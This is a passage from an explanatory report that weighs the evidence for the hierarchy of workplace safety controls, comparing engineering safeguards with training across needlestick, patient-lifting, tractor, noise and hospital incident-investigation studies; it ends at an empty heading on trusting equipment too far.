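| What the intervention changes | Examples | Interventions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | Leaflets, campaigns, classroom teaching, counselling | 11 | Weak evidence for campaigns; limited evidence that intensive discussion works |
| Behaviour | Skills training, incentives, feedback, coaching | 6 | Less effective, on limited evidence |
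| Physical condition | Strength training, stretching | 5 | No effect on accidents |
| Shared norms | Leadership training, feedback to groups | 11 | Modest effects over a short period |
| Law | New rules, inspections, penalties | 23 | Small effects, more consistent for enforcement |
| Equipment and surroundings | Machine guards, walkways, removal of hazardous materials | 19 | More effective than other approaches |
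| Administrative controls | Changes to how work is organised | 2 | Too little evidence |
| Several of these at once | A guard together with a training course | 36 | Moderate to strong effects, especially with engineering |

Seven other interventions, two of them economic incentives, complete the 120.

The evidence broadly supports the ranking. Dyreborg and colleagues found strong evidence that measures aimed at a group or an organisation achieve more than those aimed at changing individuals. They also found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did. In 1993 Guastello compared ten types of workplace programme and found smaller effects for those aimed at individuals than for more comprehensive ones, though Dyreborg and colleagues note that he did not test whether the effects were statistically significant or properly assess the quality of the studies.

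"Strong evidence" here requires at least three high-quality studies with consistent findings, meaning that their estimates all fall on the same side, for or against the intervention. If a measure did nothing, three independent studies would all favour it by chance one time in eight. The label therefore indicates some confidence about the direction of an effect, but it doesn't mean that the effect is large.

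They pooled some of the 120 results, but only when the studies had a similar type of intervention, comparison, outcome and length of follow-up, and their results didn't vary too much. The limit was an I² of 80, meaning roughly 80 per cent of the variation between studies reflected real differences between them and the rest was chance. Seven comparisons met these conditions, including engineering against usual practice and teaching against usual practice. For the other comparisons, they read the studies side by side and judged what the studies had in common.

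The law in the table has a small percentage effect, but it can still prevent many injuries if it covers a large population. In a country with 10 million workers and 30 injuries per thousand workers each year, a law that reduces injuries by 2 per cent would prevent 6,000 a year. A machine guard that halves injuries at a company with 5,000 workers and the same injury rate would prevent 75. Dyreborg and colleagues also point out that a law requiring training should have a different effect from one requiring safer equipment, so an average for "legislation" combines upper and lower levels of the hierarchy.

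### The decision to use a safeguard

Among engineering controls, effects were greater when the built-in change protected people without anyone at the worksite first having to decide to use it. This finding bears most directly on the reasons for the ranking. We would expect this difference if engineering controls work better because they remove opportunities for people to fail. There would be no obvious reason for it if they worked better only because companies spent more money on them, or because safety-minded companies were the ones that bought them.

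A manufacturer can fit a guard permanently to a saw, so that every buyer gets it, or sell the guard as an extra, so that each company decides once whether to buy it. A guard can also hinge out of the way, so that the operator decides before every cut whether to use it. All three are engineering controls, but they differ in when the safeguard can go unused, and an operator with a hinged guard has hundreds of chances a day to leave it out of the way.

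The review is slightly ambiguous about whose decision matters, because its abstract refers to a decision by workplaces and its plain-language summary refers to workers. If the problem is the operator's repeated decision, a company can solve it by buying the fixed guard. But if the company's single decision to buy the guard is also a problem, safer products will protect fewer people than expected until a regulator or manufacturer makes them standard.

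The evidence for this finding is weaker than its prominence in the review suggests. Only 19 of the interventions were engineering controls alone, and Dyreborg and colleagues did no formal subgroup analyses because they had too few studies of each type. The difference therefore comes from comparing studies that varied in many other ways, including the hazard and the industry. The pattern is plausible and has a good explanation, but it needs confirmation from studies of hazards for which several versions of the same safeguard exist.

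### Why engineering may look better than it is

Engineers usually build a guard for one identified hazard, while safety courses often try to reduce every kind of injury. Dyreborg and colleagues note this difference, and 61 of the 120 interventions used all types of injury as their outcome. A guard and a course that prevent the same number of injuries can therefore look very unequal if the guard is judged only on the injuries it targets and the course on all injuries.

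Suppose a food factory has 200 injuries a year, 20 of them from slicing machines. A new guard prevents 10 of the slicer injuries, and a study that counts only slicer injuries reports a 50 per cent reduction. At an identical factory, a course on safe slicing also prevents 10 slicer injuries, but a study that counts all injuries reports a 5 per cent reduction, from 200 to 190.

The course's effect will also be harder to detect than the guard's. If injuries happen independently, the difference between two yearly totals of about 200 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 20, so a fall of 10 would be unremarkable. For slicer injuries alone, the standard deviation is about 5.5, so the same fall stands out. A researcher could easily conclude that only the guard worked.

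However, having a specific target does give some advantage. A company must decide what to guard before it can build a guard, but it can run a safety course without knowing what injures its workers. Dyreborg and colleagues found that interventions did better when they were based on firm evidence about what caused the injuries. A training course can also be based on such evidence, and a fair test of training would use a course that is.

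The evidence that engineering outperforms training is also mostly indirect. Among the controlled studies, usual practice was by far the most common comparison, and only five comparisons were with a different type of safety measure. A reviewer might therefore have to compare how much a guard improved on usual practice in a factory with how much a course improved on usual practice on farms.

In most of these workplaces, usual practice already included some effort to prevent the injury. That effort probably often included basic training. If so, a study of a new course measured the benefit of additional training, while a study of a new guard measured the benefit of a first guard. As the tank example showed, the same measure adds much less where other safeguards already work. One more course could therefore add little even if the training everybody already had was very valuable.

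Dyreborg and colleagues also counted components in a way that favours equipment. If a company introduces fall-protection equipment and teaches workers to use it, the teaching counts as part of introducing the equipment. They reason, sensibly, that the equipment would be pointless without the instruction. But some of the most useful training in the sample is therefore counted under equipment, and the training classes contain courses given without other measures. A general campaign about falls, run alongside the new equipment, would count as a separate component, and the whole programme would go into the combined class.

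This helps explain their caution about training. They write that their results mean only that training "is not effective in the absence of other efforts", not that it has no essential role.

Even the claim that training does little by itself is stronger than the data behind it. The review lists safety training, along with campaigns, behaviour-based programmes and administrative controls, among the measures with insufficient or limited evidence. Under its rules, evidence is insufficient if it comes from only one moderate-quality study or from any number of low-quality ones. The review therefore includes both the claim that training alone does little and the point that there are too few good studies of it. The claim would be a reason for companies to spend their money on other measures, whereas the lack of good studies is a reason for researchers to run better trials.

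### What kind of training the studies tested

Training prevents an accident only if the worker learns the safe method, uses it at the right moment, and is doing a job where using it makes the difference. Suppose a course teaches the method to 80 per cent of workers, half of those change what they do, and the change prevents half of the accidents they would otherwise have had. Accidents then fall by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 per cent. A quiz at the end of the course would measure how many workers learned the method, but not how many accidents the training prevented.

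Researchers have long doubted the middle step, from attitudes to behaviour. Dyreborg and colleagues cite a 1969 review by Wicker, which concluded that attitudes probably do not predict behaviour. Later psychologists added social pressure and people's confidence in their ability to act, and the predictions improved as they included more of the person's surroundings. Most of the interventions in Dyreborg and colleagues' review were evaluated by counting injuries, but about a fifth of the outcomes were measures of risk or behaviour. Such measures could make training look more effective than it is, since a worker may behave carefully while an observer is present.

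Counting injuries doesn't remove the problem entirely. Earlier research on behaviour-based programmes, which reward safe conduct and give workers feedback, found that they consistently reduced the *reporting* of accidents. Some of that reduction may be fewer accidents, but rewarding a clean record also gives people a reason not to report them. Dyreborg and colleagues add that any benefit seems to disappear when the incentives stop, which would support the claim that built-in safeguards last longer than measures that work through people. Their pooled result for engineering provides little evidence on how long safeguards last, because it covers at most a year of follow-up.

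The courses in these studies may also have been poor. Most studies that tried to change attitudes gave no reason to expect success beyond common sense or a recommendation from the authorities. Gregersen's 1996 study of drivers was an exception, drawing on the psychologist Kurt Lewin's research on changing habits through group discussion. The review found limited evidence that intensive counselling of this kind has a strong effect one to three years later. So measures that work entirely through people can apparently succeed, and a leaflet or a lecture isn't a good test of what they can do.

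### What the studies left out

Dyreborg and colleagues finished searching for studies in July 2015, seven years before they published their systematic review, so it does not cover trials from the past eleven years. Companies now have sensors, cameras and automatic shut-offs that were less common or more expensive then, and some training has moved from classrooms to simulators. It is unclear whether those changes have widened or narrowed the gap between engineering and training.

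They also could not assess publication bias, the tendency for studies with favourable results to be published more often than others. A common check is to see whether small studies report suspiciously large effects, but that requires more comparable studies than they had for any type of intervention. The bias could favour either equipment or training, because companies that sell safer equipment and consultancies that sell courses both have reason to publicise successful trials. If it mainly favours equipment, the advantage of engineering controls is smaller than it appears.

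The sample is also uneven across industries, with 35 interventions from health care and only 10 from construction. Dyreborg and colleagues found no study that evaluated engineering controls in construction, which supplies many of the standard examples of the ranking. Guardrails may well protect roofers better than harnesses and training, but the review's evidence for that claim comes from other kinds of work.

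Only four of the studies evaluated deaths separately, because deaths are too rare to count in most workplaces. The results mostly describe frequent injuries such as cuts and strains, which are a poor guide to explosions and toxic releases. The case for keeping a smaller stock of a dangerous chemical therefore has to rest mainly on the physics of the hazard and on reasoning about rare failures.

Despite these qualifications, the review gives some support to preferring engineering over training alone. Engineering did better, combined programmes did better when they included it, and the pattern within engineering fits the explanation safety engineers had already given. The problems with the comparison leave the size of the advantage uncertain, though they don't imply that guards are useless. A company therefore shouldn't assume that an engineering control will outperform a well-designed course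 by some standard amount.

### Steps of the ranking without a test

The data provide much less evidence about the order of the individual levels. Dyreborg and colleagues put elimination, substitution and guards in the same class, so their results cannot show whether removing a hazard protects people better than replacing it, or whether either protects better than a guard. This hardly matters for complete elimination, since no trial is needed to show that workers cannot fall from a tank car if nobody climbs it. It matters more when choosing between partial measures, such as a less toxic solvent and better ventilation for the old one. The hierarchy ranks substitution above ventilation, but this review did not test that order.

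Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that 20 workers in a thousand are injured each year, and a safeguard cuts the number to 10. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a trial needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 + 0.010) / (0.020 − 0.010)² ≈ 2,350

worker-years in each group. Now suppose a researcher wants to compare two good safeguards, one that cuts injuries to 10 per thousand and another that cuts them to 12. The same formula gives about 43,000 worker-years in each group, roughly 18 times as many. The true number would be higher in both cases, because workers at the same site share machines and supervisors and so their injuries are not independent. Few employers could take part in a trial of that size, and a company that already has one good safeguard has little reason to pay for it.

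The lower end of the ranking has even less support. Only two interventions tested administrative controls by themselves, and personal protective equipment is not a separate category. Some comparisons were designed in a way that left out its effect. In one of the eye-injury studies, for example, both groups received safety glasses and only the teaching differed, so the study could measure the effect of the lessons but not of the glasses. Two interventions are far too few to show whether NIOSH is right to rank administrative controls above protective equipment or Hendershot is right to group them together.

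## What studies of single hazards show

A hospital can try to prevent needle injuries by training nurses to handle needles, giving surgeons a second pair of gloves, or buying different needles. These measures all target the same injury, so they are easier to compare than the mix of guards and courses behind the Campbell review's finding that engineering did better than training. Researchers have tested needle safeguards at nearly every level of the hierarchy. The evidence on lifting, tractors, noise and workplace infection is less complete.

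### Blunt needles and second gloves

A used needle can infect a health worker with HIV, hepatitis B or hepatitis C. Surgeons can sometimes eliminate the hazard by operating without any sharp instruments. *Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings Versus Nonsurgical Settings* (Jagger, Berguer and colleagues, 2010) cites a general surgery practice that did so in 21 per cent of its procedures. For many other operations, surgeons can substitute a blunt suture needle, which passes through muscle and the tough tissue around it but does not easily pierce skin.

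*The use of blunt needles compared to sharp needles* (Saarto, Verbeek and colleagues, 2011), one of several Cochrane systematic reviews on needles, pooled 10 randomised trials covering 2,961 operations. Surgeons with sharp needles had about one glove perforation in every three operations. Blunt needles cut perforations by 54 per cent, preventing about one perforation in every six operations. In the four trials that also counted needlesticks reported by the surgeons, blunt needles reduced them by 69 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 32 to 86 per cent. Blunt needles take more force, but surgeons in five of six studies found them acceptable. Saarto and colleagues rated this evidence as high quality and thought further trials unlikely to change the conclusion.

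Protective equipment, at the bottom of the ranking, can also produce large reductions. *Extra gloves or special types of gloves for preventing sharps injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, 2014) found moderate-quality evidence that wearing two pairs of gloves reduced perforations of the inner glove by 71 per cent, compared with perforations of a single pair. Needles pierced the outer glove about as often as they pierced a single glove, so the second pair did not stop needles from striking the hand, but it stopped many of them from getting through. Two trials with a high risk of bias found 42 per cent fewer needlestick injuries, with a confidence interval from a 79 per cent reduction to a 62 per cent increase.

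Gloves appear to outperform blunt needles, reversing the hierarchy's ranking, only when holes in gloves are counted. Blunt needles come out ahead when injuries are counted, though the evidence on gloves is too thin to say by how much. A surgical team can also use both.

### Needles that cover themselves

An injection needle has to be sharp, so manufacturers have added shields that cover the needle after use and springs that retract it. Some work automatically, while others need the nurse to slide or flip a shield into place. Comparing the two types directly tests the idea that a safeguard works better when nobody has to decide to use it. The evidence for that idea in the Campbell review came from comparing different hazards.

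Tosini, Ciotti and colleagues (2010), in *Needlestick Injury Rates According to Different Types of Safety-Engineered Devices*, surveyed 61 French hospitals that bought more than 22 million safety devices in 2005 and 2006. Staff reported 453 injuries from them, about 2 per 100,000 devices. Fully automatic devices had the lowest injury rate, followed by semi-automatic devices, shields that the user tips over the needle, and shields that the user slides along it. The order was the same after the researchers accounted for the type of procedure. The hospitals chose their own devices, so careful hospitals may have bought the automatic ones, but that would not easily explain the rise in injury rates across the four designs.

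Other comparisons are less favourable to built-in safeguards. Reddy, Lavoie and colleagues (2017), in *Devices with safety features for preventing percutaneous exposure injuries in healthcare staff*, reviewed 24 studies, 20 of which had a high risk of bias. One study of injection needles found no difference between automatic and user-activated devices. The evidence on blood collection, intravenous lines and injections was all inconsistent or of very low quality.

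Some of these null results are weak evidence about whether the devices work. In one randomised trial of a safer syringe for blood samples, the estimated injury rate was 80 per cent lower with the new syringe. Reddy and colleagues reported no considerable effect because the confidence interval ran from a 99 per cent reduction to a fourfold increase. The trial had 550 patients, far too few for an injury this rare. The reviewers warn that the lack of clear evidence does not mean the devices are ineffective.

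Four randomised trials provided moderate-quality evidence that intravenous devices with a safety feature that the user had to activate increased blood splashes by 60 per cent (interval 8 to 136 per cent). Low-quality evidence showed no such increase with automatic versions. A hospital that bought the user-activated kind could therefore have fewer needlesticks but more blood splashes.

American injury records also suggest that activation is a weak point. The International Safety Center's *EPINet Report for Needlestick and Sharp Object Injuries* (2024) lists 311 injuries in 2023 from devices with a safety feature where staff recorded whether anyone had activated it. Nobody had in 222 cases (71 per cent), while the feature was partly activated in 71 and fully activated in 18. Devices that worked rarely appear in injury records, so these figures don't show that nurses leave most safety devices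 uncovered. Some of the 222 injuries probably happened during the injection, before anyone could have covered the needle.

### Training against devices

*Prevention of Needle-Stick Injuries in Healthcare Facilities* (Tarigan, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to comparing two levels of the hierarchy on one hazard. It pools 17 studies, nearly all of which compared injury rates before and after a change.

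| What the hospital introduced | Studies | Injury rate relative to before | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.89 |
| Safer devices | 5 | 0.51 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Both | 8 | 0.38 | 0.28 to 0.50 |

A safety engineer would predict this order, but the difference between devices and training could be due to chance. Dividing 0.51 by 0.66 gives a ratio of 0.77, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of 0.53 to 1.12, which includes 1, or no difference. There is stronger evidence that adding devices to training reduces injuries more than training alone. Hospitals that introduced both had 0.58 times the relative injury rate of hospitals that introduced only training, with an interval from about 0.38 to 0.87.

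Results for training also varied much more from study to study. Tarigan and colleagues found an I² of 90 per cent for training, 53 per cent for devices and 26 per cent for the two combined. Some courses covered only standard precautions, while others also covered the risks and consequences of infection. The effect of a course is therefore harder for a hospital to predict than the effect of a device.

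Tarigan and colleagues call their evidence strong, which seems too generous. They found only one randomised trial, and in before-and-after studies, recovery from a bad year can look like a benefit of the intervention. The trial, *Interventions to prevent needle stick injuries among health care workers* (van der Molen and colleagues, 2011), randomised 23 divisions of a Dutch hospital, with 796 workers. One group of divisions got safety needles and a workshop, and another got only the workshop.

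Cheetham, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Education and training for preventing sharps injuries and splash exposures*, report that a workshop alone was associated with 54 per cent fewer recorded injuries after a year, but the confidence interval ran from an 84 per cent reduction to a 30 per cent increase. They reviewed seven studies, all with a high risk of bias, and concluded that training may reduce injuries slightly.

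Measured injury rates depend heavily on how researchers count injuries. Cheetham and colleagues found starting rates of 43 to 203 injuries per 1,000 workers a year in studies that used hospital records, and 1,800 to 7,000 in studies that used questionnaires. The workplaces differed, but a gap that large suggests that most injuries never reach the records. A course that persuades nurses to report more of their injuries could therefore appear to have failed even if it prevented some.

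### The American law of 2000

The Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act, signed in November 2000, required US employers to provide safer devices to workers exposed to blood, involve frontline staff in choosing the devices, and keep a log of injuries. In *Percutaneous Injuries before and after the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act* (2012), Phillips, Conaway and Jagger analysed 23,908 injuries at 85 hospitals between 1995 and 2005. Injury rates had been rising before the law, but they fell by about 38 per cent in 2001 and stayed well below the earlier level.

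A sudden fall in the right year is suggestive, but something else could have changed in 2001. Operating rooms provide a useful comparison because the law covered them too, and they hardly adopted the new devices. Jagger and colleagues compared the two settings at 87 hospitals, using average rates for the years before and after the law:

- Outside surgery, injuries fell from 24.1 to 16.5 per 100 occupied beds, a drop of about 32 per cent.
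- In surgery, they rose from 6.3 to 6.8, an increase of 6.5 per cent by the unrounded figures.

If the rate outside surgery had followed the surgical trend, it would have reached about 25.7. The actual rate was 36 per cent lower. General changes in reporting or in attitudes to safety should have affected both settings, so the difference supports the view that the devices accounted for much of the reduction. However, this comparison is not an experiment. Surgical staff use different instruments, and surgical residents in one survey left 51 per cent of their needlesticks unreported. Both analyses also draw on the same voluntary network of hospitals, so they don't confirm each other independently.

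Suture needles caused 43 per cent of the surgical injuries. Blunt needles were available the whole time as an effective substitute, but industry sources told Jagger and colleagues that fewer than 5 per cent of surgeons' needles in the United States were blunt. The American College of Surgeons gives 31.9 injuries for every 100,000 suture needles purchased, compared with 2.7 for syringes and needles. The surgeon usually chooses the needle, but nurses and technicians suffered about two-thirds of the injuries in surgery.

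Later experience suggests that injuries dropped once and then fell little further. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *No decline in hospital sharps injuries in 10 years*, hospitals in Massachusetts have reported roughly the same rate since 2012, with 2,743 injuries in 2022. Safer devices do not always bring even an initial drop. Schuurmans, Lutgens and colleagues (2018), in *Do safety engineered devices reduce needlestick injuries?*, found that injuries at one Dutch hospital rose from 1.9 to 2.2 per 100 workers after it introduced safer devices. Injuries from injection needles and blood-sugar needles fell, but injuries from infusion needles and one type of blood-thinner syringe increased. Staff most often blamed unsafe disposal and trouble with the safety feature.

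### Lifting patients

Nursing assistants regularly lift patients, which contributes to their high injury rate. *Do Technical Aids for Patient Handling Prevent Musculoskeletal Complaints* gives a US rate of 18.7 sprains, strains and disc tears per 1,000 nursing assistants in 2015, compared with 7.2 for construction workers. A hospital can teach staff better lifting technique. It can also buy hoists that carry the patient's weight, or adopt a no-lift policy, which restricts manual lifting and requires staff to use the equipment.

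Systematic reviews cited in *Physical exposure during patient transfer and risk of back injury* found that training in manual handling does not, by itself, lower the risk of injury. This is one of the clearer negative results for training. A possible reason is that good technique may change how a nurse's back carries the load but does not reduce the patient's weight.

The evidence for hoists is better, though reviewers disagree. *The impact of mechanical devices for lifting and transferring of patients*, a meta-analysis, reports favourable average effects on injury rates, back pain and peak spinal compression. Its prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects to expect in a new but similar workplace, were also favourable for injuries and pain, but not for spinal compression. Earlier, in 2018, Richardson and colleagues reviewed eight studies of patient lifts, rated them all weak,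 and found no evidence that lifts prevented injuries or pain among registered nurses.

The result for compression is odd because hoists should protect people mainly by reducing the load. *Physical exposure during patient transfer and risk of back injury* reports a similarly puzzling result from a cohort study. Health workers with low physical loads during transfers had lower odds of back pain a year later, but no fewer back injuries. Ceiling lifts and powered beds did produce low loads. Perhaps pain builds up over many transfers, while many injuries happen suddenly, such as when a patient slips and grabs the nearest arm. Alternatively, the no-lift programmes that reduced injuries elsewhere may have worked partly through staffing, supervision or attention to the problem. If so, hoists alone would prevent fewer injuries.

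### Tractors that overturn

Driver training and protective frames act at different points in a tractor accident. A driver who has learned to avoid steep banks and sharp turns at speed is less likely to overturn. A frame keeps the weight of the machine off a driver who stays inside it, but does not prevent the rollover. Sweden began requiring frames on new tractors in 1959, and Norway and the United States later introduced their own rules. Rollover deaths fell steeply in Sweden and Norway as tractors with frames replaced older ones. The American rule did not cover most family farms, and many tractors without frames remained in use.

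Suppose 100 tractors overturn in a year and 40 of the drivers die. If protective frames reduce the deaths to 4, driver training would have to prevent 90 of the 100 rollovers to save as many lives. By comparison, the most successful training in Tarigan and colleagues' needle studies cut injuries by 59 per cent.

National death rates can't isolate the effect of rollover frames. Tractors last for decades, so a rule for new ones takes decades to reach the whole fleet, and farming changes in the meantime. Deaths per rollover would be a better measure than deaths per tractor, because safer driving should reduce the number of rollovers, while a frame should reduce how many of them are fatal. Frames also leave some decisions to the driver, who has to fasten the seat belt. Some frames fold down to fit under trees or low doorways, and somebody has to put them back up.

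### Noise

A hearing protector's rating comes from laboratory tests on people who wear it properly throughout. At work, a small lapse can lose most of that protection. Decibels are logarithmic, and a drop of 10 means a tenth of the sound energy. If hearing damage depends on the total energy that reaches the ear, a protector rated at R decibels and worn for a fraction u of the noisy time gives an effective reduction of

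−10 log₁₀[(1 − u) + u × 10^(−R/10)].

For a protector rated at 30 decibels, over an eight-hour noisy shift:

| Time without it | Effective reduction |
|---|---|
| None | 30 dB |
| 5 minutes | about 20 dB |
| 24 minutes | about 13 dB |
| 48 minutes | about 10 dB |
| 4 hours | about 3 dB |

A machine that is 10 decibels quieter gives everyone in the room as much protection as a 30-decibel earplug gives a worker who takes it out for 48 minutes a day. This is one of the hierarchy's strongest arguments for engineering controls. It doesn't assume that workers are careless, because anyone who removes the plugs for a few conversations would lose most of the benefit.

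Poor fit has the same effect. If a gap around the plug lets in 1 per cent of the sound energy, a 30-decibel plug gives only about 20 decibels of protection, even if the worker never takes it out. Showing someone how to insert the plug could therefore add 10 decibels of protection, as much as a substantial change to the machine. Persuading people to wear protectors may be harder. *A systematic review of the interventions to promote the wearing of hearing protection* (El Dib, Atallah and colleagues, 2007) found only two randomised studies. In one, a half-hour computer session tailored to each worker's risks did no better than a video.

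Studies of hearing loss support the ranking much less than the arithmetic does. *Workplace noise exposure and the prevalence and 10-year incidence* summarises earlier research, which offers very low-quality evidence that protectors reduce hearing loss within a well-run programme and has not demonstrated a benefit from worker training or noise monitoring alone. New equipment, panels and separation of noisy machines can make a workplace significantly quieter, but researchers have not followed workers for long enough to see how much hearing this saves. A 2017 Cochrane review by Tikka and colleagues, quoted in *Population-level interventions for the primary prevention of dementia*, puts the odds of hearing loss after five years at 0.4 times the usual odds (interval 0.23 to 0.69). The dementia review uses this figure to support quieter equipment, compulsory protectors and monitoring together,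 so the figure does not show how much each measure contributes.

### A search organised by the ranking

Constantin, Noertjojo and colleagues (2024), in *What are the benefits and harms of workplace interventions*, tried to test the hierarchy on measures against COVID-19. They sorted the measures by level and looked for studies of workers outside health care. They screened more than 20,000 reports, up to April 2023, and found two eligible studies.

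- **Elimination:** one completed trial and seven still under way.
- **Engineering controls**, such as barriers between workers: nothing.
- **Administrative controls:** no completed study. One trial of a vaccine against tuberculosis, tested for protection against COVID-19, was under way.
- **Protective equipment:** no study of masks or other equipment by themselves.
- **Combinations:** one study of two Italian retail companies, which did not report any outcome the reviewers were looking for.

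The completed trial took place in English schools in 2021. At 76 schools, staff who had been in contact with an infected person isolated at home for 10 days. At 86 others, such staff took a daily rapid test for a week and came to work if it was negative. The infection rate was 35 per cent higher with testing, but the confidence interval ran from 18 per cent lower to 121 per cent higher. Staff missed 5.4 working days per 1,000 with testing and 6.5 with isolation. Both differences could be due to chance. Even a precise result would not have tested the ranking, because both policies belong to the same level of the hierarchy.

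Classifying isolation as elimination is also doubtful. The reviewers do so because isolation keeps the virus out of the building, but it is a rule that works only if people follow it, which is how NIOSH defines an administrative control. In the testing group, 71 per cent took part, whereas a guardrail works without anyone choosing to participate.

### What explains the difference

The hierarchy's order held most clearly for blunt suture needles, because surgeons don't need a sharp tip to sew muscle. A syringe needs its sharp tip until the injection is over, so a shield that covers the tip afterwards comes too late to prevent many injuries. Among the surgical injuries that Jagger and colleagues studied, 52 per cent of those from syringes and 84 per cent of those from suture needles happened during use, while passing the device, or between steps of a procedure.

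Timing also helps explain the uneven results for safety devices. An automatic shield protects the cleaner who later empties the bin and the nurse who would have forgotten to slide a manual one. Neither kind of shield does much for a surgeon's assistant whose finger is in the way of a stitch. The increase in blood splashes was the clearest reversal, since devices from the middle of the ranking did worse than the ordinary equipment they replaced because they required an extra movement next to an open blood vessel.

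Noise and lifting can harm workers gradually over years, which favours safeguards that work all day without anyone's help. Gradual harm also makes the benefit of a safeguard hard to measure, because a trial would have to follow workers long enough for their hearing or backs to deteriorate. The benefit of tractor frames is easier to measure because the harm they prevent is sudden and easy to count. A frame also protects the driver once the driver can no longer do anything.

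With an infectious disease, the workers themselves carry the hazard. An employer can improve the ventilation or put up a screen, but can remove the hazard only by keeping infected workers away, so even the measures at the top of the hierarchy depend on people staying at home when they are told to.

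## How the choice goes wrong, and when training is the right choice

American surgeons went on using sharp suture needles for years when hospitals could buy blunt ones. Evidently, people don't always adopt a better safeguard just because they know about it. An employer can err by relying on rules and training for a hazard it could have removed or guarded. It can also err by installing equipment and then neglecting the people who have to test it, repair it and cope when it fails.

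### Settling for rules and training

Roelofs, Barbeau and colleagues (2003), in *Prevention Strategies in Industrial Hygiene*, report that companies carried out 64 per cent of the administrative measures that specialists recommended, but only 25 per cent of the substitutions. The figures come from a 1999 study by Bracker and colleagues, which followed up the advice that an occupational health clinic's industrial hygienists (specialists in workplace exposures) gave in 206 consultations.

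| Type of measure | Share of the advice | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Material substitution | 8% | 25% |
| Engineering controls | 49% | 50% |
| Administrative measures | 20% | 64% |
| Training | 7% | 50% |
| Protective equipment | 16% | 51.5% |

Companies preferred administrative measures, but they were as willing to install engineering controls as to run training courses. Only substitution had a low acceptance rate, at 25 per cent, and the hygienists seldom recommended it. For every 100 recommendations of all kinds, companies carried out about two substitutions, and they would have carried out about five if they had accepted substitutions as readily as administrative measures. The 25 per cent may also come from very few cases. If each consultation produced one recommendation, it would mean about 4 substitutions out of 16, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10 to 50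 per cent.

Roelofs and colleagues found the same reluctance in 92 journal articles on chemical hazards from 1994 to 1999. Engineering controls, mostly exhaust ventilation, appeared in 72 per cent of the articles. Only 26 per cent considered reducing the hazard at its source, and 11 per cent described a workplace that had done so. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that this is because hygienists learn about ventilation in their professional training, are unsure how a substitute will perform, and usually have no power to change what a company makes or how.

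The same thing happens on Danish building sites. In *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, Ajslev, Møller and colleagues (2022) followed 12 safety coordinators for 107 working days. A coordinator looks after safety for the client where several employers share a site. Industry experts had recommended these 12 as good at the job. Of the 280 measures the coordinators got adopted, 151 were administrative, 98 were engineering measures, 21 involved protective equipment, 8 were substitutions and 2 were eliminations.

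The coordinators also failed to get 71 measures adopted, but so few measures came from the top of the ranking mainly because the coordinators rarely proposed them. Elimination and substitution together made up only 15 of their 351 attempts. They succeeded with 8 of the 10 substitutions they proposed, about the same rate as for administrative measures (81 per cent). Ajslev and colleagues suggest that experienced coordinators know what they can get and rarely propose anything beyond usual practice.

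Timing probably matters too, since about 60 per cent of the observed days fell in the building phase. *Development of a Knowledge Graph for Automatic Job Hazard Analysis* found that hazard analyses for construction jobs leave out elimination and substitution because the building method is already fixed by the time the analysis is done. The Danish count somewhat exaggerates the reliance on administrative measures. Safety meetings account for 44 of those measures, and if a meeting led to a new railing, the researchers counted the railing separately.

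### What hospitals recommend after an incident

When a patient suffers serious harm, the hospital usually investigates and recommends actions to prevent a repeat. Several research teams have graded these actions on scales based on the hierarchy of controls. A strong action changes equipment, buildings or processes so that safety depends less on what staff do. Training and reminders are typical weak actions.

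*Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded the recommendations of public hospitals in Hong Kong. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for three Australian states. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) examined reports by England's national investigation body, which addresses its advice to national organisations. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of investigation at one English mental health trust.

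| Study | Reports | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | 214 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 300 | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Peerally and colleagues | 22 | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| Challinor and colleagues, older method | 7 | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| Challinor and colleagues, newer method | 7 | 1% | 10% | 89% |

The Australian hospitals look much better than the others mainly because the studies rated actions on different scales. Bowditch and colleagues count revising an existing policy as a medium action, whereas Challinor and colleagues put it in the lowest tier. The shares of strong actions are easier to compare, and they are low everywhere. A wider review by Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, found that less than 7 per cent of recommendations might count as strong.

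These researchers all graded actions by type and did not check whether harm fell afterwards. Their results are therefore good evidence of what hospitals choose, but not evidence that the weak actions failed.

The choice depends partly on where investigators look for causes. In the Australian reports, 47 per cent of the contributing factors concerned the people involved, and 32 of the 300 investigations identified no other kind of factor. An investigator who concludes that a nurse misread a label will naturally recommend that nurses take more care. If the investigator asks why two drugs have such similar labels, the hospital may change the labels.

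Better analysis may not be enough, though. The English trust replaced root cause analysis, which traces an incident back to its causes, with an approach that examines the whole system of work. The newer reports involved families more and focused more on that system, but the share of administrative actions rose slightly. That rise could easily be chance, since the comparison covers only 14 reports on different kinds of incident.

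Investigators' lack of authority and the cost of changes also weaken recommendations. England's national investigators cannot compel anyone to act. They told Peerally and colleagues that they had softened recommendations because the recipients called them unachievable, and that the right action was sometimes impossible for lack of money or political will. Officials who received the recommendations complained that the investigators had not made a business case or measured the size of the problem. These officials also had more recommendations than they could handle, and one said that some "ended up in the bin". The investigators struggled to find anyone in the large national bodies with the power to act.

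Deadlines probably also lead investigators to choose training. The older NHS rules gave a hospital 60 working days to report on a serious and complex case. In that time, an investigator can specify a training session much more easily than a new type of pump, which someone has to evaluate, pay for and fit into existing practice.

A manager can look for this mistake in the organisation's records. If the same kind of incident keeps recurring and each report recommends reminding staff of the same policy, the organisation has probably chosen a control too low in the hierarchy. A plan that mentions no rejected alternatives is another warning sign, especially if nobody who controls design or purchasing helped to write it.

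### Trusting equipment too far

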